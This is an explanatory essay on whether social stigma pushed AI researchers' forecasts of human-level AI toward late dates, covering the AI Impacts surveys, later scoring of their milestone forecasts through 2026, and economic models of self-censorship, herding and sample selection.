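# Whether stigma biased expert forecasts of AI toward long timelines

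## The claim and the surveys it concerns

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. The level people most often ask about is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, though definitions vary. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts in 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' combined answers put human-level AI around 2060. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then improved faster than most forecasters had expected.

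One proposed explanation for the late dates is stigma. On this account, researchers who suggested before 2022 that human-level AI might be near risked looking naive or like salesmen, and lost standing among colleagues. This would have led researchers to give later dates than the evidence warranted, or to stop thinking seriously about early ones, and so affected their survey answers. Assessing this explanation depends largely on what those researchers were forecasting, which was more complicated than a single date suggests.

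### Forecasts as probability distributions

A forecaster who gives 2060 as her date for AGI has usually spread her probability over many years rather than predicted that AGI will arrive in 2060 itself. Adding up her probabilities from the present to a given year gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. Statisticians call this running total a cumulative distribution. Her 50% date is the year in which the total passes one half, so she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before that year as to arrive later or never.

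Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both gave 2061 as their 50% date in 2016, 45 years ahead. Ana thinks AGI awaits some discovery that has the same chance of coming each year, about 1.5%. Her probability of AGI within ten years is then 1 − 2^(−10/45), or about 14%. Ben thinks he knows roughly how much work remains and expects it to take 45 years. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, his probability of AGI within ten years is about one in 4,300. Had AGI arrived in 2026, Ben would have been badly wrong, but it would have been little evidence against Ana's forecast.

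A late 50% date is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because judging the forecast also requires knowing how much probability the forecaster put on the early years. Social pressure would probably affect that probability first. A researcher who feared ridicule could keep her 50% date and lower her probability for the coming decade, the part of the forecast most likely to draw disapproval.

Forecasters who specialize in AI now usually state their views as probabilities by date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI, which is a narrower event than AGI. The group member with the earliest dates had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November 2026 all the members revised their forecasts and concluded that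 it would likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with nearly identical questions. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, described the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The results of the 2024 round had not been published by then, and the forecasts at issue come from the three earlier rounds.

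| Round | Dates | Authors invited | Number contacted | Responses | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | May 3 to June 28 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24 | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sent their survey to the researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In 2022 the team invited only half of the two conferences' authors because another group was surveying the rest, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and offered respondents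 $50 each. Adding these venues seems not to have changed the results much. Where *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) checked, authors from the two original conferences answered much like the full sample.

The respondents publish AI research, but nobody chose them for skill at forecasting. In 2016, 82% of them worked in universities and 21% in industry (some did both), so the sample leaned away from the companies that would later build the leading language models. Most of the people invited did not respond, which could have skewed the results if they differed from those who did (a selection effect). The 2016 team looked up a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, but this check could not show whether their opinions about AGI differed.

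The survey invitations were vague about the subject, so a researcher who found talk of AGI embarrassing had little reason to decline. The team also kept answers confidential in 2016 and promised in 2023 to anonymize the results, so colleagues would not learn what date a respondent had given.

Each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative distribution. The team gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years would pass before the event became that likely. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability of the event within each. For the main question the longest period was 40 years because of a typing error in 2016, which the team kept in later rounds so the results would stay comparable.

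Getting from these answers to a single date takes two steps. The analysts first fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then average the curves. If F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) are the fitted distributions of n respondents, the combined forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year t in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Both steps involve judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out. The result mixes each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people, and it need not match the date that any respondent gave. It also limits what stigma could do. If social pressure delayed the forecasts of only some respondents, the headline date would move by no more than theirs did, and probably by a good deal less.

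The event has two definitions. Most respondents answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The instructions in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told them to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." The instructions also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a respondent who expected a war to halt research was supposed to leave that out of the forecast.

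Fewer people answered the question about full automation of labor. In 2023, 774 answered it, compared with 1,714 for the HLMI question. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. As with HLMI, the question was about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. Before answering it, respondents estimated when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable, as well as one job that they expected to be among the last. Respondents have put HLMI and full automation many decades apart, although a world with HLMI would seem to have full automation already or be close to it.

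HLMI is a demanding standard. An earlier survey had used the same name for a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person, and the 2016 team deliberately made its definition harder to meet. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and the machine has to be cheaper as well as better. AGI in the sense of mental work could arrive well before HLMI. A researcher who privately expected AGI in 2040 could honestly give 2060 for HLMI if she thought robots would lag.

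Respondents also estimated when AI would reach narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. The 2016 round had 32 of these and the 2023 round had 39, and each respondent was given four at random. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Many of the predicted dates were within a decade, so people can already check them against events, unlike a date around 2060.

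The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey, a shift of one year after six years of progress in machine learning. AI Impacts first reported the second date as 2059; Grace and colleagues later revised it after small changes to their code and data cleaning. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also gives the dates as 2061 and 2060. The 2022 survey closed about four months before the release of ChatGPT.

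### Yudkowsky's 2017 essay

The clearest early statement of the stigma claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In a 2017 essay, he argued that people should not wait for a sign that AGI was close before working on its dangers, because he thought no such sign would come. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, and cited an experiment in which people in a smoke-filled room stayed put when those around them looked calm. He expected any evidence that AGI was near to remain open to dispute, so nobody could act on it without the risk of looking foolish.

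Yudkowsky's main evidence was a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others kept quiet. During questions, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do with AI in the next two years.

After a silence, two panelists offered answers, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One answer was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other concerned Winograd schemas, short language puzzles in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best programs were then getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the panelist felt confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later, the best score jumped unexpectedly to around 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote, the prediction had not been proved wrong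 and had a year left to run.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had not consulted whatever picture they had of progress in their field until his question forced them to. He called their earlier talk of distant AGI "socially desirable verbal behavior" meant to reduce hype and please the audience. He reasoned that someone who really knew what would be impossible in ten years should easily be able to make weaker predictions about the next two.

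The story is thin evidence, because Yudkowsky told it from memory, about one panel, while arguing a case. The question was also harder than it sounds, since naming the *least* impressive thing that will not happen in two years requires knowing the exact limit of what the field can do. A panelist could be sure that an advanced capability was far off without knowing that limit. The panelists were also speaking in public, where a specific prediction could later embarrass them. Yudkowsky joked that, with Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind in the room, anything too easy would become a DeepMind project. The silence suggests that the panelists had no detailed forecast behind their confidence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that confidence came from fear for their reputations.

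Yudkowsky also did not claim that the people predicting AGI soon were any better. He doubted that most of the talk on either side was based on a model of progress, and he thought that nobody could time such a development more than a year or two ahead. But he argued that social pressure mainly discouraged short timelines. He expected that the signs would have to become blatant before people felt free to say that AGI might be ten years off, partly because past hype had led to disappointment and lost funding.

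He also gave explanations for late dates that don't involve stigma. Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with current tools, he wrote, and forget that the tools will improve. Even people at the front of a field misjudge how far off an advance is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

The panelists in Yudkowsky's essay had never worked out a date of their own, so they gave the respectable answer. This differs from reporting bias, which is how people often imagine stigma working, where a researcher believes 2035 but tells the survey 2060. Confidentiality would remove much of the reason to hide a date, but it would do little for someone who has only the respectable answer to give.

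### The argument in four premises

To get from a conference panel to the survey dates, the stigma claim needs four things to be true.

1. The forecasts were too late. AI experts, like most other forecasters, expected slower progress than occurred in the 18 months to October 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But those were other forecasts, made later. The answers from 2016 and 2022 need checking on their own, and if they were about right there is no error for stigma to explain.
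2. Early dates carried a net social cost. Some researchers surely lost respect for talking about AGI. Bold predictions can also bring attention and money, so the penalty has to outweigh the reward, and it has to do so for the kind of person who answered these surveys.
3. That cost changed what the surveys recorded. A panelist speaks in front of colleagues and a survey respondent does not. The pressure must therefore have worked on what researchers believed, on what they bothered to think about, on who entered the field or answered the invitation, or on habits of speech strong enough to survive anonymity.
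4. The effect was large beside the rival causes. Suppose the combined date was twenty years too late and stigma accounts for two of them. The claim would then be true, and nearly useless as an explanation.

Some of the premises could be true and others false. If early dates carried a stigma that didn't affect survey answers, it would still have distorted what researchers told journalists and one another, and the surveys would be a better guide to their real opinions than their public remarks. If the stigma did affect survey answers but moved the dates only slightly, most of the error would have to come from honest uncertainty, anchoring (the pull of a number already in mind), or the wording of the questions.

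Stigma can also be one of several causes that shape the same person's forecast. A respondent in 2016 might have judged AGI distant because her own programs kept failing, settled on a round number like fifty years, and never revisited it because nobody she respected took earlier dates seriously. Without the stigma, her answer might have changed by twenty years or not at all, and nobody could tell which from her answer alone.

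## Where the forecasts were wrong and where they were right

It is too early to check the forecast of HLMI by about 2060, but many of the milestone dates have passed. Comparing those dates with what happened is the only direct test of the stigma claim's first premise, that the forecasts were too late.

### Two gradings of the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey about six and a half years after it closed. He used the median answers from the half of the sample that had given years for the three fixed probabilities. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a leading lab could achieve it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with what respondents had expected to be feasible a year before that, 5.5 years after the survey.

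His yardstick was the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. If pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gives to milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not, then over N milestones

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Respondents had given a 90% chance to AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker and, by Levermore's method, a 10% chance to AI writing simple Python algorithms. AI could do both, so the poker forecast added only 0.01 to the sum, while the Python forecast added 0.81.

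The respondents scored 0.21 over the 32 milestones, where lower is better. Levermore calculated that they would have scored 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his post) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Shifts of 1.2 times in either direction also made the score worse. He estimated that respondents had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then, and he judged that it had reached ten. The 2016 respondents therefore showed no general lean toward late dates.

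The respondents were much better at predicting how many milestones would be met than which ones. A forecaster who expected nine successes and gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Levermore scored the respondents somewhat harshly, because he rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three they had supplied. For example, they gave the Python milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and he credited them with only 10% at 5.5 years.

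Even so, the forecasts erred in opposite directions on different kinds of task, and these errors largely cancel in a single total. About 70% of the total penalty comes from six milestones in language, code or perception that Levermore's method put at 10% and that AI had reached anyway: rebuilding a scene in 3D from video, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining a game-playing program's moves, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Of seven other milestones to which respondents had given even odds, AI had not reached four: beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. *Language models surprised us*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, described the same split, with language and programming ahead of the 2016 forecasts and games and robotics behind them.

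The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey by comparing each median 50% date with the year AI reached the milestone. He found that six milestones came early and six came late, with "no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism." A strict reading of his table gives at least eight late milestones, because three arrived up to a year after their predicted dates. That would make the 2016 respondents slightly too optimistic, if anything. The only outcome outside their 90% range was Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by 2022.

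Alexander and Levermore both had to make judgment calls, which they argued over in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of Levermore's post. Alexander counted the high-school history essay as done. Levermore did not, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He conceded on StarCraft, since DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to counting the Python milestone as met, because the milestone required a system that could work out how to sort a list from a specification and some examples, and language models had trained on public code that already contained the answer.

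These disputes have a limited effect on the result. When Levermore tried counting the essay, the total rose to 11 milestones and the respondents' score worsened to 0.24. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or sooner still gave a worse score, 0.29 in both cases.

### The surveys of 2019 and 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed forecasts made in late 2019 by 296 researchers who had published at ICML and NeurIPS the year before. The survey repeated 18 milestones from 2016, and the new respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of them. The biggest shifts were for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates (29 years earlier), and for writing a *New York Times* bestseller (25 years earlier). The date for proving publishable theorems moved up by 12 years. Opinion probably changed more than these dates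 did, because the new respondents were asked when each milestone would be publicly achieved, which is a stricter test than when it would be feasible.

Their HLMI forecast hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues used one method for both surveys and got a 50% date of 2058 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for their own. They had relaxed the definition for new respondents, from every task to more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which should have made the date earlier. They also recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that could be chance.

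The 2016 respondents had expected about four milestones to be reached by January 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted two, a gap well within the range of chance. Pluribus had beaten top players at poker in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The 2016 respondents had put even odds on the Atari milestone by late 2033. Those surveyed in 2019 said 2024, which was closer but still too late, since the result came out about six months after the survey.

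So at the start of 2022 the 2016 forecasts looked about right or a little optimistic. The forecasts that researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey that summer were far less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than their median dates and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance each of coming as early as they did.

The "none later" part of that result is uninformative because no milestone could have been late yet. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, for Angry Birds. AI had also already reached at least three of the nine milestones when the survey opened, which raises a separate question about how carefully people answered.

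The forecasts were still badly wrong. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT met five new milestones within months of the survey, while respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. Respondents had also moved their forecast for the history essay from 2023, which was exactly right, to 2025. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

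More of the 2022 forecast dates have passed since Alexander wrote, and they make the picture a little less stark. Respondents expected AI to beat the best players at Angry Birds by 2024 and at StarCraft by 2025, and both dates seem to have passed without a public win. The mathematics forecasts were clearly better in 2022 than in 2016. The median date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and AI reached that milestone in December 2025. The theorem date moved from 2066 to 2037, which was still about a decade late but far closer than before. Accuracy collapsed mostly on language tasks, where the 2016 respondents had been luckiest.

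### The ten-year forecasts in December 2026

The other half of the 2016 sample had estimated the chance that each milestone would be reached within ten years. Neither Levermore nor Alexander could score those answers in 2023, because the ten years didn't end until mid-2026. Results from later in 2026 still count as evidence, because a milestone that a lab reached in the autumn was probably no more than a year's work away at the deadline.

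The median probabilities that AI Impacts published for the 32 milestones add up to 12.91, or about 13 expected successes. This sum is a simplification because it treats the medians as one forecaster's answers. The half of the sample that gave years instead of probabilities was more optimistic. Its median answers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least even odds within ten years, which implies at least 18 successes.

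The table compares the expected numbers with what AI had done by December 2026. "Met" covers the ten milestones that Levermore counted in 2023, plus the essay, the Putnam and a running race. "Open" covers milestones that both graders marked as unmet in 2023 and that lack later evidence. AI would very likely meet several of these today, including translation.

| Group | Milestones | Expected | Met | Disputed | Not shown | Open |
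| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language, sound, images and code | 19 | 7.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 12.9 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

The minimum count of 13 almost exactly matches the forecast. The true number is almost certainly higher, but how much higher depends on the open milestones. The results for each group are more informative than the total.

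**Language and code.** By 2023, AI had already met more of these milestones than expected, with nine still open. In the most telling case, writing an essay, respondents asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance within ten years, while those asked for years gave even odds within seven, which was right. Each question went to a random half of the researchers, and only the probability forecast looks too cautious.

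The survey's largest error was in mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam by 2026. In December 2025, Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each part of the exam began. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), Axiom's paper, reports that its system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the twelve problems within the exam time and the other four over the following days. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives a top score of 110 out of 120 and a median of 2 among the 4,335 students who sat the exam. Eight problems are worth at most 80 points, so AxiomProver fell short of the best student within the exam time. Still, it's hard to argue that a year's work couldn't close that gap. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad,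 the main contest for high-school students, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Respondents also gave a 5% chance to AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The full wording required AI to do this "routinely and autonomously," and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed the results. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's January prediction, that AI probably would not write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch that year, as "beaten in spirit." Several people had replied that AI could not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. The proving itself is no longer in doubt. A strict grader could still dispute whether AI does this "routinely," or who chose the questions, but would have trouble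 defending 2066, the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance.

**Games.** The respondents were too confident, at least on the public record. They were most confident about Angry Birds, at 90%. Human players were still unbeaten at an AI conference in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*, and *DeepPHY* (2025) still used 34 levels of the game to test AI agents. But the question was about what a top lab *could* do, and Levermore thought the main reason nobody had done it was that no lab had seriously tried. The forecast may have overestimated labs' interest in the game rather than the technology. That explanation fits StarCraft, at 70%, less well, since DeepMind did try and stopped just short of champion level.

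Whether two other game milestones have been met depends on who is grading. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met in 2020, while both Levermore and Alexander marked it unmet. The other milestone required an AI that, after less than ten minutes of play, could play a random computer game, even a difficult one, about as well as a human novice. Respondents gave that a 25% chance. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that comes close. It cleared all 183 public levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games, in 57% of the actions that the human baseline needed. Longer commercial games are harder for agents. Fable needed about 50 hours to finish a Pokémon game in June 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence. Agents playing the card game *Slay the Spire* won six of ten runs at the easiest setting but none of the 21 runs played two levels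 higher, even with software built for that game.

**Robotics.** Respondents gave a 30% chance to a two-legged robot beating the fastest humans over 5 kilometers of city streets. According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 without remote control. It finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance.

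Laundry had looked easier to respondents, at 55%, but it has turned out harder. The milestone asks a robot to fold as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French company Gobano folded towels through an 18-hour shift with a 99.5% success rate, but at only 68% of a human worker's output. It folded only towels, which are less varied than clothes. The American company Sunday placed its Memo robot in 20 homes in autumn 2026, where it handled 1,860 garments and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026). Sunday's figures don't compare the robot's speed with a person's. Robots can now fold laundry, but nobody has shown one doing it as fast as the milestone requires.

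The ten-year forecasts do worse when scored milestone by milestone than the matching totals suggest. Even if every disputed and open milestone were resolved in the respondents' favor, their Brier score over all 32 would be about 0.25, no better than if they had answered 50% for every milestone. Counting Angry Birds and StarCraft as achieved, on the view that a determined lab could have won both, would improve the score to 0.21. The two largest penalties come from giving the Putnam too low a probability and Angry Birds too high a one.

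### What this means for the HLMI date

Only one part of the 2016 HLMI forecast can be checked so far. Respondents who gave probabilities put a median of 1% on HLMI within ten years, and it did not arrive. This is very weak evidence for their forecast, because a forecaster who had given it 20% would also have expected no HLMI by 2026.

The milestone forecasts also can't substitute for the HLMI forecast. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the dates respondents gave for the two, so people who expected AI to reach the Putnam milestone soon did not reliably expect HLMI soon. HLMI also includes physical work, so if AI can solve open problems in mathematics but folds towels at two-thirds of human speed, progress is not obviously ahead of a forecast of 2061.

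The first premise, that experts underestimated AI, therefore holds only in part. The 2016 respondents predicted dates that were too late for mathematics and much of language and code, but too early for laundry and some games. The 2022 respondents' dates for language were years too late, and the systems that proved them wrong were released within months of the survey.

That pattern is hard to explain if researchers simply gave later dates to avoid sounding like enthusiasts, since the same people readily predicted that a robot would soon fold shirts. It is more compatible with stigma affecting only the forecasts closest to AGI. Researchers in 2016 didn't risk their reputation by predicting a better Angry Birds player, but machines that write, reason and prove theorems are much closer to what people mean by AGI, and a researcher wary of discussing AGI might have been wary of predicting them.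 The 2022 results are harder to explain this way, because stigma would have to account for forecasts of language abilities getting worse over six years while forecasts of mathematical abilities got much better.

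## How stigma could lengthen a forecast

If researchers lost respect for predicting early AGI, that stigma could have lengthened survey forecasts in several ways. Researchers could have reported later dates than they believed, or people who expected AGI early could have been missing from the sample. Researchers could also have avoided thinking about the question, or sincerely adopted the dates of colleagues who were holding back their real views. Each of these would affect the data differently, so anyone testing the stigma claim has to decide which one to look for.

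### What counts as stigma

Stigma here means the loss of standing a person expects from being seen to hold or voice a view. The economist Glenn Loury described the general pattern in *Self-censorship* (1993). Every group has norms about what its members should believe on sensitive questions, and members think less of anyone they suspect of disagreeing. A researcher who fears ridicule will keep just as quiet if the fear is mistaken.

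Scientific caution can produce the same silence, since a cautious researcher may decline to name a date when the evidence is poor. But poor evidence is as good a reason to doubt "not for fifty years" as to doubt "within fifteen," so caution alone should widen the range of her forecast, which usually means putting more probability on the early years. If she demands strong evidence only for early dates, something besides caution is influencing her. That could be stigma or a reasonable belief that technologies usually take longer than enthusiasts expect.

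Researchers also learn from one another. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) imagine 100 investors who have separately assessed an emerging market, 20 of them favorably and 80 unfavorably. If the first few to act happen to be optimists, several pessimists may change their minds and invest too, and eventually most of the 100 follow. This can happen without anyone fearing for their reputation, because the followers think the first investors know something. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, also treat learning from others and concern for reputation as separate causes of herding. A researcher who moved her date from 2035 to 2050 after listening to respected colleagues may have been learning from them in the same way.

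Dislike of hype is harder to separate from stigma. Someone who blames inflated promises for past collapses in AI funding may criticize bold forecasts because she thinks they are wrong or harmful, without thinking less of the people who make them. Dislike of hype becomes a source of stigma when her colleagues expect her to treat those people as hype promoters.

Stigma affected a forecast if the forecast would have been different had nobody in the field expected to lose standing over it. This test covers the whole field because a forecaster who wasn't afraid herself may still have learned from people who were.

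### Reporting a later date than one believes

The best-known theory of this kind of misreporting comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who calls it preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was still telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak.

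In his model, a person has a private preference x, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference y, which is the one she conveys to others. She chooses y to maximize

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x)

where R is the benefit to her reputation of being known for y, and N is the satisfaction of keeping her integrity, which falls as y moves away from x. She ignores any effect on the government because one person's opinion hardly matters. If R favors the popular side strongly enough, she will support it in public while opposing it in private. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* draws out the difficulty for anyone who collects data on opinions, since people may be expressing only their public preferences.

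People in Kuran's model end up fully on one side or the other, but a forecaster can compromise. Let p be the number of years until AGI in her private forecast, n the number that her colleagues consider respectable, and r the number she reports. Suppose she pays a cost of (r − p)² for departing from her own view and w(r − n)² for departing from the norm, where w is the weight she gives the norm relative to accuracy. The total cost is lowest when

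r = (p + wn) / (1 + w)

If she privately expects AGI in 20 years, the norm is 50 and w is 0.5, she reports (20 + 25) / 1.5 = 30 years. If she fully trusted a promise of anonymity, w would fall to zero and she would report 20 years.

The same formula moves late dates earlier, so a colleague who privately expects AGI in 80 years would report 70. A norm therefore makes the field's average forecast later only if the norm is later than the average private forecast. If the two are equal, the norm just bunches the answers together, and if the norm is earlier, it moves the average earlier.

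A penalty aimed specifically at early dates works differently. A forecaster who predicts AGI too early may look foolish, but one who predicts it too late will have made the same mistake as many others. Suppose the penalty for each year too early is three times the penalty for each year too late. Making her stated date one year later saves a forecaster three units of penalty if AGI has not arrived by the original date and adds one unit if it has. If F is the probability she privately gives to AGI arriving by her stated date, the expected gain and loss balance when F = 3(1 − F), or F = 0.75. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by stating the 75th percentile of her private forecast.

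How much this delays her date depends on how uncertain she is. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and her private 50% date is 20 years away, then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20), which reaches 0.75 at 40 years, so the penalty doubles the time to her date. If her uncertainty instead follows a bell curve centered on 20 years with a standard deviation of ten, the 75th percentile is only about 27 years away.

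This explanation fits public remarks better than it fits the AI Impacts surveys. A panelist who says "about forty years" can honestly mean the date she is comfortable defending. A survey respondent who privately believed 20 years but gave 40 for her 50% date would have been answering falsely, and would have had little to gain from it when the survey was confidential.

Forecasters may also copy one another to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations in the labor market sometimes imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In the paper's model, two people act in turn, and each wants to look like a good forecaster.

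A researcher can benefit from copying a colleague's forecast. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and half of all AI researchers are good judges of which it will be, but nobody knows which half. The good judges all see the same clue, which is right 80% of the time. Each of the others sees a separate clue that is no better than a coin flip. A senior researcher says "late," but a junior researcher's clue points to "early."

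Nobody will learn the answer for decades, so onlookers can judge the junior researcher only by whether she agrees with her senior. If they assume that both report their clues honestly, they will put the chance that she is a good judge at 60% when she agrees and 33% when she disagrees. She therefore does better by agreeing, whatever her own clue was. Onlookers who realize this will stop treating her agreement as a good sign, but their estimate when she agrees will only fall back to 50%, which is still higher than 33%.

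Scharfstein and Stein thought forecasters would herd only if the good ones saw similar clues. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this condition generally isn't necessary. Even if the good judges in the example made their mistakes independently, onlookers would put the junior researcher's chance of being a good judge at 54% if she agreed and 45% if she disagreed, so agreeing would still help her reputation.

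Herding can make forecasts earlier or later. If the senior researcher had given an early date, the junior one would have had the same reason to copy it. Herding can lengthen a field's forecasts only if the people whom others copy have given late dates, and it doesn't explain why they gave them.

### People missing from the sample

Stigma could also have lengthened the combined forecast, even if everyone who answered was honest, by keeping some people with short timelines out of the sample. Suppose half of the people able to judge expect AGI in 20 years and half expect it in 60, for an average of 40. If half of the first group is missing, the rest of that group makes up a third of the sample, and the average rises to (20 + 2 × 60) / 3, or about 47 years.

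AI Impacts combined forecasts by averaging probability curves rather than dates, but the effect would be about the same size. If each person in the example thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, the point at which the combined forecast reaches 50% moves from about 33 years away to about 40.

People who expected AI to arrive early could be missing from a survey's results because they ignored the survey, left AI research or never entered it. Making the survey anonymous would not add them. But their absence is an effect of stigma only if they were absent because they expected to lose standing. A researcher who joined a company for the money, and stopped publishing because her employer wanted secrecy, would be missing for reasons other than stigma.

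Selection could also make the combined date too early. A student who thinks AGI is near has an unusually good reason to study AI, and a researcher who finds the subject exciting may be more willing to fill out a survey about it. The seven-year delay in the example above also depends on a large imbalance, in which half of the people with early dates are missing and nobody is missing from the other group.

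### Avoiding the question

Some researchers may have had no private forecast to hide, as Yudkowsky suspected of the conference panelists. If thinking about AGI seemed like something cranks did, a researcher could have gone years without using what she knew of the field to estimate when AGI would arrive, and then given a survey the answer that sounded sensible.

Kuran (1993) argues in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* that when social pressure leads people to misstate their beliefs, public discussion becomes poorer. People rely on that discussion to form their own understanding, so their private knowledge suffers too. A belief that people treat as unthinkable can eventually become "unthought," meaning that they no longer consider it.

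Avoidance and misreporting can produce the same average in a survey. If two-thirds of respondents have thought about AGI and honestly say 20 years, and the rest repeat the respectable 50, the average is 30. The average would also be 30 if everyone privately expected 20 but reported 30. The individual answers would differ, because avoidance would produce clusters at 20 and 50, while misreporting would put everyone near 30.

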